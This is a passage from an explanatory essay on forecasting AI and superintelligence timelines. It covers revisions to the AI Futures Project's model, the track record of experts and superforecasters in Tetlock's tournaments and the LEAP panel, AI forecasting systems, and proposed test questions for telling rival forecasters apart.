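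The less favourable reading is that the model is too loose to forecast with, because the modellers can adjust it to fit whatever has just happened. Lifland's experience partly supports this. In 2025 the original model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he used 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he was glad he had done so and added time to the new model's forecast for the same reason. By November he expected a SAR, a more advanced system, in 2027. If he is right this time, the original model's forecast was too late and his adjustment increased the error.

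The model was specific enough to test, since it gave the November result such a low probability. If METR is right, the model's prediction failed. The bigger problem is that the group could not say why. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations, including wrong parameters and a wrong structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They were then forecasting the next year with a model that they knew had a fault they didn't understand.

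The miss should therefore reduce confidence in the model as well as change its dates. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the August model and 20% confident in a vaguer alternative. If the August model gave METR's result a 4% chance and the alternative gave it a 20% chance, their confidence in the August model should fall to about 44%. They would still have good reason to expect faster progress than they did before, but their range of dates should widen, whereas the November methods mostly point to a single year.

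TheZvi makes a different criticism, that people who changed their forecasts dramatically in November should have done so months earlier. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, and staff at the leading companies had been warning about the pace for some time. The criticism is persuasive if those reports were trustworthy. But companies' own estimates are weak evidence, so it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside assessment, even a heavily redacted one.

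### How to tell the two readings apart

A statistical test can show whether forecasters overreact to news. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin calculated how much a well-calibrated forecaster's probability should move before a question is settled. The squares of the changes in probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's first probability. For an event that starts at 30%, this is 0.21, equivalent to about two swings of 30 percentage points. Totals well above p(1 − p) across many questions would mean that the forecaster is responding to noise.

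One question is weak evidence, so the AI Futures Project would need to publish probabilities for many fixed events and update them all each quarter. It already keeps past forecasts on its website, but the milestones have changed. Until August the project was also unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now assumes that development goes as fast as technically possible.

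That condition makes the November forecast harder to check. If no SAR arrives in 2027 and companies have paused some of their work, the group can reasonably say that the forecast no longer applies. The definition also makes checking harder, because it concerns what a company would prefer in a choice it is unlikely to face. Before 2027 begins, the group could state how large a speed-up its model predicts by May and by September, and what would count as a deliberate slowdown. It could also leave the November version unchanged and grade it alongside any later ones. If the unchanged version predicted the next two measurements well, people would have a much better reason to trust its dates.

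## The record of experts, superforecasters and forecasting platforms

Informed people disagree so much about how soon superintelligence could arrive that it makes sense to check who has been right before. Forecasters' accuracy has been measured, but almost entirely on questions that were resolved within a year or two.

### Skill over months and over decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began building a record of expert forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed respected analysts disagreeing on basic points about how the cold war was going. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. He published the results in 2005, and Harford compares the experts' accuracy to a dart-throwing chimpanzee's.

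Tetlock later found people who did much better, and called them superforecasters. They can see further ahead than ordinary forecasters, but even the 300-day forecasts described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cover less than a year. There is little evidence about anyone's accuracy over decades, or about whether superforecasters keep their advantage on technical subjects such as AI.

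Some old forecasts about AI can now be checked. In a 2013 essay for MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser discussed an early 1970s poll that asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. The most common answer was "more than 50 years". Muehlhauser thought they had done pretty well, although that answer sets no upper limit. But *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reprints the full results, in which 37 respondents answered fifty years or less and 25 answered "more than 50". Most of those who gave a figure were therefore too early.

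Experts have also predicted milestones too late. In 1989, 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One correctly guessed 1997, 13 guessed earlier years, 28 guessed later years and one said never. Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' strength and was almost exactly right. Tetlock likewise found simple extrapolation hard to beat in political forecasting. But chess had two decades of steady progress and a target that everyone could locate on the scale of playing strength, whereas superintelligence has no such target.

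### A tournament about the far future

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock heads, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts that later researchers could use to compare short-range and long-range forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this tournament against such probabilities. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk generally. They forecast alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

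Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains that one aim was to give people a reason to take distant questions seriously. Another was to find out whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of long-range accuracy.

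People with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. This may not mean that better forecasters were less worried. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with the group's opinions more than insight into the future.

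The two groups' forecasts about AI differed widely. For one question, both groups predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert 2046. Metaculus users at that time predicted 2028 for an easier milestone and 2040 for a harder one, so the superforecasters expected this intermediate milestone twenty years later than Metaculus users expected the harder one.

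Another question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050, while AI experts gave 9% and 46%. But only five AI experts answered, so the 9% is the median of five answers.

Some of the answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year, at 15%. When asked about growth of that size without any mention of AI, the same group put the chance at 5% by 2100. An event cannot be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so at least one of these figures reflects the wording of the question.

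Wording had an even larger effect on the general public. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited a result in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised its researchers, and guessed that experts and superforecasters were less susceptible, though nobody in the discussion knew how much less.

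### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of paid debate hardly changed either group's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs. Participants faced little risk of embarrassment from the results on distant questions. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

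Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. They said that forecasting took longer than they expected, that other people's notes were hasty, and that feedback could take more than a week. One had forgotten the question by the time feedback arrived. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Disagreement about AGI dates explains only a little of the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' risk estimates. Among respondents to the later survey, the median expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about nine times the median superforecaster's. When both groups were told to assume AGI by 2070, the median expert's estimate was still six times as high. One commenter thought the groups really disagreed about whether to take the inside view or the outside view, and that four months of exchanging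 facts would not resolve that disagreement.

### How the AI questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
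| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four of these events happened mainly because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence favouring the AI experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the events were unrelated.

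It is also unclear what the experts understood better. On climate technology, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

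Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. As individuals, they did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but it had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. This is less surprising given that the participants most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on the announcement. Forecasters who make the same predictions for 2025 get the same accuracy score, even if they disagree about 2100.

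### What forecasters say now

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. In its 2023 survey, the median dates were 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are hard to reconcile if respondents considered only what machines could do, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. Many respondents may have had this in mind, but Sarma and colleagues also report that different wordings of the same question can shift the median by ten to fifteen years.

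The 2047 figure was thirteen years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. Similar surveys published in 2017 and 2019 had medians of 2061 and 2060, so researchers' expectations barely changed for several years and then moved by more than a decade in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The change may have been justified, but it suggests that respondents had based their earlier estimates on little they were sure of.

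The best source for 2026 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, company leaders, economists and policy researchers whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. It defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

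Superforecasters gave a median of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, their forecast had been more than a decade later than the experts'. The questions and the experts differed, so we cannot measure the change exactly, but the common view that superforecasters are more sceptical than experts seems out of date.

The panel may still be underestimating the pace of progress. All three groups gave median forecasts of between 3 and 3.5 hours for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026, and METR published a result in that range before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year.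 The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if Alpöge's proof is sound, the experts gave a low probability to a success that came about a year later.

One of the panel's questions also produced forecasts that are easy to misread. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported the answers as if they were probabilities, and the institute corrected this after readers objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a third of the panel to call it rapid, would still answer "33% rapid".

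A 2026 study led by Ezra Karger asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to assign probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the groups gave fairly similar probabilities, with superforecasters leaning towards slower progress. The groups also estimated economic growth in each scenario, and even with rapid AI progress, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies is therefore about how very capable AI would affect the economy, which forecasts of AI capabilities cannot settle.

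Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus has shrunk from about fifty years to about five, even on questions that require skill with robots. Few of these sources cover superintelligence itself. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and 75% within thirty. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets a higher bar, a system that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this comes within two years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on when AGI will arrive, so his AGI date adds little to theirs.

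| Who and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI on sale outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
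| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

### Why a quiet year settles so little

A year without superintelligence can be weak evidence about which forecaster is right. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving each year, and a bold one gives it 20%. The cautious forecaster then gives a year without it a 98% chance, and the bold one gives it 80%. If such a year passes, the evidence favours the cautious forecaster by 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the cautious one about a 55% chance of being right.

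Suppose a bold forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving each year, and a cautious one gives it 2%. If it arrives, that would favour the bold forecaster by 10 to 1. It would take between eleven and twelve years without superintelligence to favour the cautious forecaster as strongly. The cautious forecaster can therefore look sensible every year until superintelligence arrives, but many such years must pass before the record counts strongly against the bold one.

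A real example is the tournament's question on whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has not affirmed it by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. If he has, it will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but too late for the forecast to be useful to most people.

Real forecasts are even harder to tell apart than this, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion in the 2030s may agree with the sceptics about what will happen by 2027.

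### Who becomes an expert

Experts know more about AI than other people do, but people who expect AI to transform the world also have more reason to become experts. Muehlhauser noticed a similar problem with public predictions, since someone who thinks AI is imminent is more likely to publish a date. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

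Müller and Bostrom surveyed people who had attended conferences on AGI and the 100 most cited AI researchers. About 65% of the conference group replied, but only 29% of the most cited researchers did. The groups' median dates for human-level AI were fairly close, at 2040 for the conference group and 2050 for the most cited researchers. They differed much more on whether superintelligence would follow within thirty years, with median probabilities of 90% and 50% respectively. Selection bias may therefore distort estimates of an intelligence explosion more than estimates of AGI.

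Superforecasters were selected differently, mainly for their accuracy on short-term questions about politics and economics, where the usual answer is that nothing dramatic happens. Assuming no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. A forecaster who learned from such questions to distrust predictions of upheaval would usually be right, but would be misled if an upheaval were coming.

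A poll of experts therefore partly measures who entered the field and who replied, and adding more respondents chosen the same way would not fix that. None of this shows that either group is wrong about superintelligence.

### From ordinary questions to unprecedented ones

AI systems can now forecast, and they may help show how far forecasting skill carries over. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest to forecast world events, for the first time. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. Wilson (2026), in *Spring 2026 FutureEval Analysis*, found that professional forecasters were still slightly ahead of the bots in a Metaculus tournament.

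These systems' forecasting record is not a good reason to trust a date they give for superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, describes how quickly that record may stop applying. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Experts there would not guess whether today's systems are better at such questions than an average clever person. If skill can fall that much when a question becomes conditional, we should not assume that it carries over from next month's election to an event with no precedent.

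Researchers can test these systems on past events in a way they can't test people, by restricting them to the information available at an earlier date. Developers already do this, checking the resulting forecasts against what happened. A system trained only on texts from before 1990 could make thousands of forecasts for 2010, and researchers could see whether the versions that were most accurate one year ahead were also most accurate twenty years ahead. Keeping all later information out of the training data would be difficult, and old texts are scarcer. But Big Think reports that it will take ten to twenty years before the tournament can even begin to show whether people who forecast well in the short run also do so in the long run.

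### Questions that would separate the camps soonest

A good test question will be answered soon, and the two sides give it very different probabilities. Suppose sceptics and believers in fast progress disagree on ten unrelated questions, and each side gives 70% to its own answer and 30% to the other side's. If one side's 70% forecasts are well calibrated, it should be right on about seven questions and wrong on three. Each right answer favours that side by 7 to 3, and each wrong answer counts against it by the same ratio, so the ten results together would favour it by (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than ten quiet years would provide in the earlier example.

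Some popular questions fail this test. The expert panel's forecasters expect AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks in 2028 or 2030, depending on the group, but a sceptic who thinks benchmarks are misleading could accept either date. Questions about economic growth divide the camps better, but growth responds slowly to AI. Even the panellists who expect a lot from AI do not expect its effects to appear in national accounts for some years.

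The AI Futures Project's November forecast is easier to test. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so its median member might give about 2% by the end of 2027. If no such system exists by then, the result will favour the panel by about 2 to 1 over someone who said 50%, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range. If one does exist, the result will favour the 50% forecast by about 25 to 1. However, the definitions differ, and a deliberate slowdown would leave the question open.

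Success rates on real research work may be the most useful measure. Naam's figure for the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success is 16 minutes. If that length doubles every four months, it will be about three hours by the end of 2027. If it doubles every 19 months, as OpenAI's own figures roughly suggested, it will be about 27 minutes. Even a noisy measurement could distinguish these outcomes, if OpenAI keeps publishing comparable data.

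Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance what a test result would mean. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up if systems achieved certain hypothetical test results. Once a system achieves one of these results, anyone can compare the actual speed-up with each group's prediction.

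Tetlock recommends a stricter version, adversarial collaboration, which the institute has also used. Rival camps first agree on exactly what they disagree about and on tests that would settle part of it. They then state how far each side would have to change its view after each result. For instance, Naam and Kokotajlo could agree now that Kokotajlo will move his dates later if OpenAI's figure is under an hour at the end of 2027, and that Naam will move his earlier if it is over two hours.
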